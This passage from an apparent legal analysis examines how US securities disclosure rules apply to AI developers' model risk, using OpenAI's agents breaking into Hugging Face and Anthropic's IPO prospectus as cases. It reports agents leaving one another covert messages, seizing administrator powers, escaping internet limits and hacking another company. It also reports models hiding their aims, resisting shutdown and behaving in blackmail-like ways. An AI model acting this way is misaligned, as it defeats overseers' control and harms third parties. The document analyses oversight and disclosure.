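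The theft of a developer's best unreleased model would very probably be material. The SEC has described a similar case, in which a company whose intellectual property is stolen may suffer no harm at first but can foresee harm as the thieves sell it on. The theft of an old model that competitors have long overtaken might not be material. In either case, danger to the public matters only insofar as it affects the company. If criminals removed the model's safeguards and used it to design weapons, materiality under Item 1.05 would depend on the resulting lawsuits and lost customers.

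When a developer's own agents alter its systems, it can be hard to decide what they had permission to do. In May 2026 some of OpenAI's agents used passwords that the company had given them to leave one another messages in an internal software store. They had permission to use the store, but not for that purpose, so it is arguable whether their actions were authorised. In June agents gave themselves administrator powers over the same store, which was clearly unauthorised. A developer that grants its agents very broad permissions will have fewer unauthorised occurrences to assess without being any safer.

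Most such episodes would be too small to report on their own. But the SEC included "a series of related unauthorized occurrences" in the definition because several incidents can be material together even if none is material alone. A listed developer that had lost control of its agents as often as California alleges OpenAI did would have to consider whether the episodes were related, perhaps because they involved the same model or weakness.

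The definition of a cyber incident works least well when a developer's agents break into another company's systems. The attack is unauthorised and runs through the developer's computers, as the definition requires, but it must also endanger the developer's own systems or information. An attack that harmed only the other company would not qualify, even if the developer later had to pay ruinous damages.

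In practice, many such attacks would still qualify as cyber incidents. If the agents had to defeat the developer's own security to get out, they endangered its systems in the process. The attack might also qualify if the developer was a customer of the company its agents attacked, since the systems a company uses for its own information count as its systems. But if the developer had given its agents free access to the internet and kept nothing on the other company's computers, it might have no cyber incident to report. A developer that tries to contain its agents can therefore have more to disclose than one that does not.

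A developer in that position could still make a voluntary announcement under Item 8.01 of Form 8-K, which covers any other event the company thinks investors should know about. US securities law does not generally require companies to publish all material news immediately.

Finding a dangerous capability in a test is not a cyber incident. If a properly run test shows that a model could help a novice make a biological weapon, nothing unauthorised has happened, and the developer's systems are no less secure than before. Item 1.05 would not require the company to tell investors about the finding, even though it might be the most important thing the company learns all year.

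If a model is very good at hacking, somebody could use it to attack its developer. Item 106 covers potential occurrences as well as actual ones, so if a test revealed this ability and the risk to the company was material, the developer might have to discuss that risk in its next annual report. It could do so in general terms, many months after the test.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face began when OpenAI tested how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model, could hack. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models broke into Hugging Face while looking for material that would help them complete the tests. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the attack.

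| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8–26 May | Agents in training tried to get around limits on internet access and began leaving one another messages in the software store. By 26 May some had reached the internet. Around then, an internal team saw an agent using the messages and going online against the rules. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a hacking test gained administrators' powers over the store. A security tool raised an alert the next day. Staff traced the activity to the test, and those on call advised that it did not have to stop. |
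| 4–7 July | The agents' heavy use knocked out the store. Staff discovered that the agents had taken it over, shut it down and blocked the weaknesses they had found. Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different weakness. From 11 July they broke into Hugging Face's systems. |
| 16–17 July | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered an intrusion. OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. |
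| 19 July | Agents took control of parts of OpenAI's research systems, and a security tool raised an alert. |
| 20 July | OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the intrusion, told Hugging Face and blocked the test. |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed the attack to the public. |

At Hugging Face, the agents ran their own code on 41 of the servers that process datasets. They gained administrator-level access to one group of machines and copied passwords, some internal data and four private code repositories. At OpenAI, they compromised the software store and some of the research computers. OpenAI says its custom ​ers' data and products were unaffected.

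If a listed company whose only business was AI had gone through the same events, it would have had a cyber incident by 5 July at the latest, since its staff knew by then that agents had taken over an internal system without permission. It would have had to decide without unreasonable delay whether the incident was material. On the facts known that day, it could reasonably have decided that it was not, and so made no filing, because the store was an internal tool, no customer had suffered, and the staff believed they were fixing the problem.

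By 20 July the company would have known that its agents had attacked another business. It could hardly have treated this as only the other business's incident, because the agents had first broken through its own defences and it was also a customer of Hugging Face. It would also have been hard to call the incident immaterial. Investigations and lawsuits were likely, customers might have wondered what else the agents could do, and five days later OpenAI stopped all work with the research model. If the company had found the incident material on Monday 20 July, its filing would have been due on Friday 24 July.

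OpenAI told the public on 21 July, three days before that deadline, so Item 1.05 would not have brought the news out sooner. Any difference it made would have come from forcing someone senior to assess the earlier episodes. OpenAI admits that, in hindsight, some early signs could have triggered an earlier response. An internal team had seen some of the agents' messages in May, but in early July the leaders in charge of detecting and responding to incidents did not grasp the messages' importance.

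Even for a listed company, this pressure would have been fairly weak. The rules do not define "discovery" or specify whose knowledge counts, and an engineer who sees an odd message in a training run may not think of it as a security matter. Whether anyone else learns of it depends on the company's procedures.

The filing could have been short. It would have had to state that agents under test had gained unauthorised access to the company's research systems and, through them, to another company's. It would also have had to give rough dates and describe the likely consequences for the business. The company would not normally have had to disclose that staff had seen warnings in May and June, or whether anyone had told the board. Investors would have learned much less from the filing than from the technical report that OpenAI chose to publish.

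Other companies might also have had to consider filing. A listed business that kept confidential data with Hugging Face would have had to ask whether the agents had reached it, because the reporting rule covers systems that a company uses, even if it does not own them. The agents also exploited flaws in the software store, which is made by JFrog, a listed company. But they did so on a copy that OpenAI ran itself, so on these facts JFrog's own systems were not in danger.

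### Enforcement after the SolarWinds case

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of information security, Timothy Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about weaknesses in the company's cyber defences before and after the Russian attack on its software, but the case largely failed.

Paul Engelmayer, a federal judge in New York, dismissed most of the SEC's claims in July 2024. These included a claim that SolarWinds had poor controls for deciding what to disclose, because its staff had ranked two earlier incidents too low for senior executives to hear about them. Engelmayer answered that mistakes can happen in a reasonably designed system. He let the SEC continue with a fraud claim about a description of security practices on SolarWinds's website. In November 2025 the SEC dropped that claim too, without a penalty or the right to bring it again. It added that the decision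 did not necessarily reflect its position on any other case.

The events at SolarWinds took place before Item 1.05 existed, so the outcome of the case does not affect that rule. But Judge Engelmayer's reasoning would help a listed developer whose on-call staff misjudged a rogue agent. If the company had a sensible procedure for escalating incidents, it could argue that one misjudgment did not make the procedure defective. A company with no procedure for incidents involving its own models would have a much weaker defence.

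The SEC is the main authority that can punish a company for failing to file under Item 1.05, and investors cannot easily take its place if it loses interest. The 2023 rules protect companies from claims under the main anti-fraud provision for merely failing to file. A company that files late can also still use a quick procedure for selling new shares. But investors can sue over a false statement in a form that the company did file. A company worried mainly about shareholder lawsuits may therefore think it safer not to file than to file in a hurry.

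### A separate item for AI incidents

Strauss and colleagues propose that the SEC add an item to Form 8-K for AI incidents, modelled on Item 1.05. A company would have to report a development arising from its use of AI that had a meaningful effect on its operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results. Their examples include a model that misprices loans, an error that requires a company to compensate customers, and the sudden loss of another company's model that a product depends on.

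They also propose a yearly section on AI, much like Item 106, in which companies would explain how they test and monitor their systems and which of their managers and directors are accountable for AI. They would reverse the 2012 changes that make it easier to stay private, so that the disclosure rules also cover the largest private developers.

Their main evidence is a collection of 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings that 1,741 companies made between November 2022 and September 2025. A small language model classed the tone of the 7,440 filings with enough text as positive in 66.6 percent of cases, negative in 18.4 percent and neutral in 15.1 percent. Most filings announced deals or financial results, and safety seldom came up. The largest technology companies made few of the filings. Amazon made 14 and Microsoft made 10.

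These figures show that companies use the form mostly for good news about AI, which suggests that an investor reading these filings would learn very little about how AI goes wrong. The figures do not show that companies hid bad news, because the researchers had no count of AI failures that should have led to a filing, and companies in any field announce many more contracts than disasters.

Strauss and colleagues also write that the cyber rules seem to have worked, making reports faster and easier to compare. But they cite the SEC's own 2023 release, which came out before the rules had any effect.

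Their proposed item would close the gap over attacks on other companies. A developer whose agents broke into Hugging Face would have to report it if the consequences for its own business were serious enough, even if the agents had damaged nothing belonging to the developer. The item would not cover a dangerous capability found in a test. The researchers tie reporting to business effects rather than to what a model can do, because courts and investors already understand business effects. This makes the proposal practical, but investors would usually hear about a danger only after it had started to cost money.

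### The campaign to repeal the rules

By contrast, five financial trade associations want the SEC to repeal both Item 1.05 and Item 106. They made their case in April 2026 in SIFMA's *Comment on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), which follows a 2025 petition against Item 1.05.

The associations mainly object that Item 1.05 makes companies announce an attack while they may still be fighting it. The announcement can alert the attackers and attract others, and criminals have threatened to report their victims to the SEC unless the victims pay a ransom. The associations also consider the national security delay too narrow and too slow to help. Banks must already report cyber incidents confidentially under at least ten federal requirements, and the associations argue that older disclosure rules cover anything investors need.

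This argument is serious when the attackers are outside hackers, and it would also apply to stolen model weights. It is much weaker when the attackers are the company's own agents, because the company can stop the test. The associations also quote two SEC commissioners who want the agency to treat hacked companies as "victims of a crime, rather than perpetrators of one". OpenAI could not call itself a victim of the attack on Hugging Face. AI developers also don't have to file the many confidential reports that banks owe federal regulators, although some must report certain incidents to California.

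The associations point out that filings under Item 1.05 more than halved in 2025, while companies made about 50 cyber-related filings under the voluntary Item 8.01 after May 2024. They take this as proof that companies do not need Item 1.05. But at least part of the shift seems to be a response to a senior SEC official, who warned companies in May 2024 not to use Item 1.05 for immaterial incidents.

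The associations object that Item 106 singles out one risk among many and shows hackers who does what at each company. They also complain that companies now publish very similar descriptions of their oversight, and that some may have changed their internal processes to match the rule and one another. If so, Item 106 has influenced how companies are run, which the SEC said it did not intend. That would be encouraging for anyone who hopes a disclosure rule could get boards to pay attention to model risk, but the similar wording also suggests that some companies may have copied the description without changing much else.

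If the SEC keeps the rules, the associations want it to narrow them by counting only incidents that cause actual harm and serious disruption, leaving out systems that a company does not control, and deleting the words about a series of related occurrences. The deletion would matter a lot to AI developers because agents can misbehave many times in small ways, and a company that could judge each episode separately might never have to report any of them.

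### What the SEC has done since

The SEC does not appear to have proposed changing Item 1.05 or Item 106 by early December 2026. None of the proposals that the securities lawyer Haughey (2026) listed in *Securities Alert* on 1 September would change either item. Later in September, the SEC (2026) proposed to rescind its rule on shareholder proposals. In November, it proposed to simplify what companies disclose about executives' pay, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Executive and Director Compensation Disclosure Reforms* (2026).

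The repeal campaign still has better prospects than the proposal for an AI item. The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, has said the agency's disclosure rules have grown far too large, and in December 2025 he declined to require specific disclosures about AI, according to SIFMA. Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* reports that Commissioner Mark Uyeda has suggested streamlining Item 106. Haughey expects a broader proposal on disclosure practices, probably in 2027, which would be an obvious place to change the cyber rules.

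Item 1.05 could become more important if the SEC adopts its May 2026 proposal to let companies publish regular reports every six months instead of every three, with up to 45 days to prepare each half-yearly report. If the SEC also repealed Item 1.05, a listed developer whose agents ran out of control in early January might not have to file a regular report covering the episode until mid-August.

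## When is model risk material, and what must directors check before signing a prospectus?

A listed developer must report a cyber incident within four business days only if the incident is material, and most other duties to inform investors also depend on materiality. Materiality matters most when a company first sells shares to the public. If the registration statement contains a material error, every director who cannot prove they looked into the facts is personally liable to the buyers. No other rule in American law gives directors such a direct reason to find out about model risk, and Anthropic's directors became subject to it in November 2026.

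### What a reasonable investor would want to know

The US Supreme Court defined materiality in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a dispute over what shareholders should have been told before they voted on a takeover. It held that a fact is material only if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important, because it significantly changes the "total mix" of available information. The Court rejected a lower court's broader test, which counted every fact that a shareholder "might" consider important, because it thought this would lead nervous companies to bury shareholders in trivia.

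Facts that investors already know add little to the mix of information available to them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Leaving this well-known figure out of a prospectus would be unlikely, by itself, to mislead investors. Leaving out a bad test result known only inside the company would be more likely to mislead them.

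The court addressed uncertain events in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988). Basic, which made heat-resistant materials for the steel industry, publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks and then announced a merger. Shareholders who had sold too cheaply in the meantime sued. The company argued that talks become material only when the two sides have agreed in principle on price and structure. The court rejected that rule and told judges to consider both how likely an event is and how much it would matter to the company. A merger is about the biggest thing that can happen to a small company, so talks can be material long before a deal is certain.

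Even a small chance of an event that would ruin the company may likewise be material. But the court gave no formula or threshold, so a board has to supply the numbers itself.

### An example with invented figures

Suppose that, before its model shut down several hospitals, investors valued the imaginary developer Tern at $100 billion, and that each year it had a 2 percent chance of an incident that would destroy a fifth of its value. The expected loss would be 2 percent of $20 billion, or $400 million a year, which is 0.4 percent of the company's value. Technology shares often move by more than that in a single morning, so the risk looks trivial.

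However, the risk returns every year. Over ten years, the chance of at least one such incident is about 18 percent. People buy shares in AI developers for profits they expect far in the future, and each year's risk eats into those profits. A standard formula captures this:

Value = C ÷ (r − g + pL)

Here C is the cash the company can pay out next year, r is the return investors demand, g is the growth they expect if nothing goes wrong, p is the yearly chance of an incident and L is the share of value it would destroy. If r is 4 percentage points above g and there is no risk of an incident, Tern is worth 25 times its payout. Adding the risk widens the gap to 4.4 points, and Tern is worth only 22.7 times its payout, about 9 percent less. Other probabilities give these results:

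| Yearly chance of losing a fifth of the company | Expected loss in a year | Reduction in what an informed investor would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | $20 million | 0.5 percent |
| 0.5 percent | $100 million | 2.4 percent |
| 2 percent | $400 million | 9.1 percent |
| 5 percent | $1 billion | 20 percent |

Almost any investor would care about a 9 percent difference, but few would care about half a percent. Accountants often use 5 percent as a starting point when judging errors in a company's accounts, but in 1999 the SEC's staff warned them not to assume that smaller errors are harmless.

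News can be material because it changes the estimate of the risk. If investors assume a 0.5 percent chance and Tern's researchers conclude from a new test that the true figure is 2 percent, the shares are worth about 7 percent less than their price, so the test result would be material even though nothing has gone wrong.

The table shows that whether the risk is material depends almost entirely on the estimated chance of a serious AI accident, which nobody can estimate to within a factor of ten. An optimistic board could honestly choose a number that makes the risk immaterial.

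### Harm that shareholders do not bear

Shareholders can lose no more than they paid for their shares. Suppose Tern, an AI developer worth $100 billion, runs a 0.1 percent yearly chance of an incident that does $2 trillion of damage. The company would pay what it could, go bankrupt and leave $1.9 trillion unpaid. The expected yearly loss is $100 million for shareholders and $1.9 billion for everyone else. Only the $100 million counts toward materiality, so to an investor this catastrophe looks the same as a 0.5 percent yearly chance of losing a fifth of the company, even though it would do a hundred times as much damage.

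Harm to outsiders often reaches shareholders through lawsuits, new laws and lost customers. Judging materiality by the effect on shareholders fails worst when victims cannot trace the harm to a particular model, or when the harm is too large for any company to pay for.

An event that ended the whole market would be an even stranger case. If AI killed everyone, all investments would be worthless, so the danger gives an investor no reason to prefer another company's shares to Tern's. On that reasoning, even a 10 percent chance of extinction would be immaterial. Most people would find that absurd, since a reasonable investor also wants to stay alive. Before Anthropic's offering, the website The State of AI called a warning about extinction "either the most material risk factor ever filed or a category error". Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* drafted one, which said that the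 company's products might cause civilisation to collapse even if nobody misused them.

Lawyers can mostly avoid the question of whether a risk of killing everyone is material to shareholders. A model capable of that could much more easily cause a lesser disaster, or frighten a government into shutting its developer down, and either would plainly matter to shareholders. The State of AI predicted that Anthropic would describe the danger in terms of more familiar risks like these, and Anthropic largely did. As a result, investors read about the consequences for the business but learn little about how likely the disaster itself is.

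### Evidence that falls short of proof

Safety tests often produce a few alarming results among thousands of ordinary ones. Companies cannot dismiss those results merely because they are not statistically significant. *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), a Supreme Court case, involved a company that earned about 70 percent of its sales from Zicam, a cold remedy. Doctors had told Matrixx about patients who lost their sense of smell after using Zicam, and some users had sued. Matrixx kept predicting strong growth without mentioning the reports or the lawsuits. It argued that the reports were too few to be statistically significant and therefore could not be material.

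The justices unanimously disagreed. Doctors and regulators act on evidence that falls short of statistical significance, so investors may reasonably care about it too. But the court added that the mere existence of complaints is not enough, and that judges should look at their source, content and context.

Suppose a new Tern model tries to copy itself to an outside server in three of 10,000 test runs, and the previous model never did. The difference could be chance, but under *Matrixx*, Tern could not dismiss the result for that reason alone. It would have to ask what happened in the three runs, whether its researchers could explain them, and what customers would do if they found out. Most odd results would still be immaterial.

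### Silence, half-truths and stale warnings

A company does not always have to publish a material fact. Macquarie Infrastructure owned tanks that stored high-sulphur fuel oil, and it did not discuss a coming international limit on sulphur in ships' fuel. When it later announced that customers were giving up storage, its shares fell about 41 percent. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue over pure silence under the main anti-fraud rule, even if the SEC's rules required the company to speak, but they can sue over half-truths, statements that mislead because of what they leave out.

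So a listed developer that never mentions its biological weapons tests does not commit this kind of fraud by withholding a bad result. But if it announces that a new model passed its safety tests and omits the one it failed, it has told a half-truth. This distinction gives cautious companies a reason to publish less about safety.

A risk warning can also mislead investors if it says something might happen when it already has. In 2018 Google's staff discovered that a fault in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users for about three years. Staff warned executives in an internal memo that disclosure would probably attract regulators' attention. Google's parent company, Alphabet, then told investors in two quarterly reports that its risk factors had not materially changed. Its earlier warnings had described privacy failures as something that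 could happen. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, let the shareholders' suit go ahead on the grounds that such a warning can mislead, and Alphabet later settled for $350 million.

The same court went further against Facebook in 2023. Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could damage its business, although it knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had already misused such data. Facebook argued that its business had not yet been harmed. The court held that the warning could still mislead because it presented the misuse itself as hypothetical. Facebook appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in 2024 and then dismissed the appeal without deciding it. Another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, took a more lenient view of risk warnings in 2015, so the outcome may depend on where shareholders sue.

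A developer in California takes a legal risk if it publishes the sentence "Our models could deceive us" after one of its models has already done so. Whoever writes that sentence needs to know what happened in testing, but the lawyers who draft risk factors usually spend little time with the testers.

### Section 11 and the duty to investigate

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 covers false statements, half-truths and omissions of required information in a registration statement. The SEC requires a company to describe the material factors that make its shares risky, so omitting one can create liability. Buyers must show that the registration statement contained a material error or omission when it took effect. They do not have to prove that anyone lied, and they usually do not have to show that they read the statement.

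The company is liable even if it acted in good faith. Every director is liable too, including one who did not sign, unless he or she can prove the defence of reasonable investigation. The standard for that defence is the care a prudent person would take in managing his own property. It varies with the director's job and knowledge, so a director who also runs the company's safety team would have to do more than a retired banker.

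Directors can rely more on experts. They do not need to investigate audited accounts unless they have reasonable grounds to doubt the auditor. But this lighter rule applies only if the registration statement presents the material as coming from an expert, who must consent in writing and accept liability for it. An outside evaluator of AI models would have little reason to consent, since one mistake could bankrupt it. Without that consent, directors have the full duty to investigate a description of a model's behaviour, even if an evaluator supplied the facts. Delaware law gives more protection to directors who rely on such reports in good faith.

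Writing "we believe" before a claim gives only a little protection. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not a false statement just because it proves wrong. But it can still mislead if the company doesn't disclose that it made none of the inquiries a reasonable investor would expect. A developer could therefore be liable for writing "we believe our safeguards are effective" without disclosing that nobody had tested them against a determined attacker.

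A director who discovers an error and cannot get it corrected can avoid liability by resigning before the registration statement takes effect and telling both the company and the SEC in writing that he or she will not be responsible for it. The threat of such a resignation could give a single safety-minded director considerable influence in the last week before an offering.

### What counts as investigating

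The classic case is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corporation* (1968). BarChris built bowling alleys and sold bonds to the public in 1961, about a year and a half before it went bankrupt. In its registration statement, BarChris reported $6.9 million in unfilled orders when it had about $2.4 million, and concealed that many customers had fallen behind on their payments.

One outside director, a banker named Auslander, had joined the board a month before the offering. He had asked other banks about BarChris and heard good things, and the company's leaders had assured him that the registration statement was in order. He signed a signature page that was not attached to any document. Judge Edward McLean accepted that Auslander could trust the auditors' figures, but held him liable for errors in the rest of the statement. McLean did not excuse him for being new, because a prudent person would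 not put his own money into something he knew so little about.

McLean also held liable two of the company's founders who had little formal education and may not have understood the registration statement. The underwriters, the banks that sold the bonds, had asked sensible questions and received reassuring answers, but they had not checked the answers against the company's records. McLean thought that an investigation consisting only of questions would add nothing to the company's word.

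Even a defence that rests on audited accounts can fail if there were red flags that called for more questions. WorldCom, a telephone company, had hidden billions of dollars of running costs by treating them as investments, and it sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001. In 2004 Judge Denise Cote ruled that the underwriters could not automatically rely on the auditor. WorldCom had reported much lower costs for using other companies' lines, relative to its revenue, than its competitors did, and a jury could find that this was a red flag. The ruling concerned banks, but directors have essentially the same defence. In 2005 twelve former WorldCom directors agreed to pay almost $25 million of their own money to settle.

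Directors rarely pay settlements themselves, because insurance usually covers them. An outside director who did not know of the error also generally owes only the part of the damages that matches his or her share of the blame. Directors mainly fear section 11 because they must prove their own defense and cannot rely on the charter clause that protects careless directors under Delaware law.

A safety result can look too good compared with competitors', as WorldCom's reported costs did. If a developer reports that its model almost never deceives testers, while competitors' similar models regularly do, a careful director would ask whether the model is unusually honest or the test is unusually easy for the model to recognize.

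### Anthropic's offering

Anthropic filed its registration statement, known as an S-1, on 26 October 2026 and its first amendment on 2 November. *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (Anthropic, 2026), dated 17 November, lists a proposed price of $70 to $78 per share. The final price was $83, which valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (Krudy, 2026).

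Anthropic's registration statement took effect on 18 November, and its shares began trading on Nasdaq the next day. Anthropic (2026) announced on 20 November that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares in the offering for about $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders. Anthropic is now also subject to Item 1.05.

Section 11 caps the total that investors can recover at the price of the shares offered to the public, here about $93.5 billion. If the shares fell a fifth below the offering price and buyers could show a material error, their claims could reach roughly $18.7 billion, less any part of the fall that the defendants proved had another cause. Buyers have at most three years from the offering to sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *Slack v. Pirani* (2023) that they must also show that their shares came from the registered offering,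 which becomes hard once early investors start selling unregistered shares on the same market. Section 11 does not cover the further $26 billion of shares that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and four other companies bought in a separate, unregistered sale.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic's 335-page filing has 93 pages of risk factors, compared with 38 in SpaceX's, according to Ortutay (2026) in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*. Anthropic's risk factors total 69,800 words, over four times as many as Meta's, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. Length is a poor measure of candour, since a long list also protects a company against complaints that it left something out.

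Anthropic warns that sufficiently advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if developers do not build and run it with appropriate safeguards. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the passage at length. Anthropic presents this as a concern that people inside and outside the company have raised. On more specific dangers, it often separates events that have happened from those that may follow:

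| Subject | What Anthropic discloses as fact | What it warns may happen | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | Its most capable models have shown abilities that could meaningfully help people develop chemical, biological or other dangerous weapons | Future models will probably show them too | ABC News |
| Safeguards | People or models have got around them | It may happen again, or the safeguards may fail | ABC News |
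| Concealment | Models have become better at defeating some safety techniques, including by hiding their aims or behaviour | Anthropic may become less able to measure how well aligned its models are | Nolan |
| Resistance | AI models, including its own, have behaved in ways resembling blackmail and have tried to resist shutdown | AI could try to manipulate people | Mills |
| Break-ins | Four of its models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during hacking tests | Autonomous systems could take harmful actions at scale | Mills, ABC News |

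Lawyers who know the Alphabet and Facebook rulings seem to have written the middle column. Anthropic has its headquarters in San Francisco, within the Ninth Circuit. It concedes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". A prospectus that described such failures as only possible would have repeated Facebook's mistake.

In one of the break-ins, a model found a password, used it to gain administrator privileges, collected more credentials, changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic reports that it found no evidence that the four models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. That reassurance depends on how thoroughly the company looked, so it is a good example of a statement that a director ought to check.

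Anthropic also warns that it could face a public backlash and sweeping regulation after a serious accident with any frontier developer's model. Its directors would therefore have had some reason to learn what had gone wrong at OpenAI as well as in their own company.

Anthropic also tells investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage", as Zeballos-Roig reports in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It adds that no single insurer, and perhaps not even the whole insurance industry, could pay for the worst AI accident. Sellers (2026) notes in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that the company has promised to cover some losses without limit, that it faces rising costs for directors' insurance, and that its policies did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement. An accident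 could therefore consume shareholders' investment, and victims might go unpaid, as in the Tern example.

Anthropic changed its risk factors during the offering. On 2 November it added that it "may imminently meet" its safety policy's definition of dramatically faster progress due to AI, according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). In its amended filing of 10 November, it told investors that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace rather than what it had observed from current models. Section 11 tests a registration statement on the day it takes effect. If the company had left the earlier wording in place until 18 November, the statement would have presented as a possibility something the company had already concluded was true.

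### What critics say is missing

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the prospectus covers AI's risks to Anthropic's shareholders but ignores those to everyone else. He compares the prospectus with a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam, and finds one passing mention of people relying too much on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", in which Anthropic would have to explain who checks its AI and whether those people have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

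He is right about the prospectus, but the gap exists mostly because the legal test covers only what matters to investors. His argument that some of these harms will eventually cost shareholders money is more useful legally, because such harms can be material. He would have to show that the amount is large enough, and he seems far from showing that for the loss of skills among a customer's doctors.

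In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) argues that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats alignment problems mostly as routine, and plays down the danger to sound like a normal business. The phrase "concerns have been raised" could describe a few worried researchers, so it conceals that the chief executive himself gives odds of at least one in ten. Before the filing, The State of AI had warned that if Anthropic underplayed the risk, its head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, would be publicly on record contradicting it.

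A court would probably not find this misleading. Both men's views were widely known before the offering, so they were part of the total mix of information, and Anthropic told investors that some of its own people shared the concern. The complaint would be stronger if internal estimates were much worse than the public ones.

### What an Anthropic director could have checked

No court appears to have decided what section 11 requires of a director whose company describes the behaviour of AI models. *BarChris* suggests that directors start with the claims they can check against a record. For the break-ins, a director could have asked for the full list of incidents in testing, to see whether only four models were involved and whether the summary was fair. To check the claim that the models had not tried to evade oversight, the director could have asked the people who reviewed the models' activity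 what they had been unable to see.

Directors can have lawyers and outside specialists examine the records, as long as the directors read the findings and follow up on anything strange. *WorldCom* suggests that public criticism deserves particular attention, so METR's objection to an earlier Anthropic risk assessment would have been worth raising with both METR and Anthropic before the offering.

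A director with no technical training would also have needed help to understand the answers. After *BarChris*, a director can hardly plead that alignment research was too difficult to follow. Anthropic itself warns that its models are getting better at hiding their aims, so even an excellent investigation could leave the main question open. The law requires directors to have reasonable grounds to believe that the prospectus is true, and the honest course may be to say in it how little the tests can prove.

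### Disclosure controls

Section 11 tests a company's disclosures on one day. Afterwards, a listed company must permanently maintain what the SEC calls "disclosure controls and procedures", a system that gathers the information required in its public reports and passes it to senior management in time to decide what to disclose. Every quarter, the chief executive and the chief financial officer must evaluate the system and certify their conclusions. Anthropic's executives will first do so in its annual report for 2026, due by the end of March 2027.

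In 2021 the SEC fined the title insurer First American about $490,000 after a journalist told the company that its website was exposing customers' documents. Executives issued a public statement without knowing that their security staff had found the flaw months earlier and had not fixed it. The SEC penalised the company because the staff who knew about the flaw had no reliable way of informing the people who wrote the statement. It did not accuse the executives of lying. OpenAI, which was not a listed company, had a similar communication problem in the summer of 2026. One team had seen agents' messages, but the leaders handling an incident did not grasp the importance of those messages.

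The SEC went further in 2023 against the video game maker Activision Blizzard. Activision had warned investors that it might struggle to keep good staff, but it did not collect complaints of workplace misconduct from across the company, so managers could not judge whether the problem was worth disclosing. It paid $35 million to settle this and a separate charge about whistleblowers. By the same logic, a developer that warns investors about misaligned models should have a way to collect evidence of misalignment. SEC Commissioner Hester Peirce dissented, objecting that this reasoning could turn almost anything inside a company into information for investors. The judge in the SEC's case against SolarWinds later took a narrower view, and the present SEC seems unlikely to revive the broad one.

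These controls also only have to get information to management, not to the board. The executives who certify them must warn the board's audit committee about fraud and serious weaknesses in financial controls, but not about dangerous models. A majority of directors must sign the annual report, but under the main anti-fraud rule, investors would have to show that a director knew the report was misleading or was reckless about whether it was. Directors again have a duty to investigate if the company sells more registered shares to the public, because such offerings usually incorporate its latest annual report.

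The rules did not anticipate that a developer's reporting system might get some of its information from the models it reports on. Anthropic tells investors that its models write a growing share of its code and increasingly carry out its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Its executives may therefore have to certify such a system.

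## Does the company's legal form change the duty, and who can enforce it?

A company's legal form affects whose interests its directors should weigh, and therefore what they ought to find out, but it has much less effect on whether they are held liable for failing to find out. Anthropic and OpenAI are public benefit corporations, while most of their large competitors belong to ordinary companies. In both kinds of company, those who can enforce directors' duties are mostly shareholders and state officials. Members of the public injured by an AI model cannot sue to enforce those duties.

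### Six developers compared

| Developer | Legal form and state | Stock market | Who chooses the directors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Public benefit corporation, Delaware | Nasdaq | An outside trust chooses four of seven; the founders' votes decide the other three |
| OpenAI | Public benefit corporation, Delaware | Unlisted | The non-profit OpenAI Foundation |
| Alphabet, owner of Google | Ordinary company, Delaware | Nasdaq | Shareholders; the two founders hold about half the votes |
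| Meta | Ordinary company, Delaware | Nasdaq | Shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes |
| Microsoft | Ordinary company, Washington State | Nasdaq | Shareholders, none with control |
| SpaceX, owner of xAI | Ordinary company, Texas | Nasdaq | Shareholders; Elon Musk holds most of the votes |

Delaware's Caremark duty applies directly to the first four. Washington's courts often follow Delaware where they have no precedent of their own, so Microsoft's directors should probably expect similar treatment. Texas, by contrast, has made directors much harder to sue.

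A company can also change its form. xAI was a Nevada benefit corporation until it gave up that status in 2024. In Delaware, a majority vote of shareholders has been enough to make such a change since 2020, unless the charter requires more.

### The balancing duty

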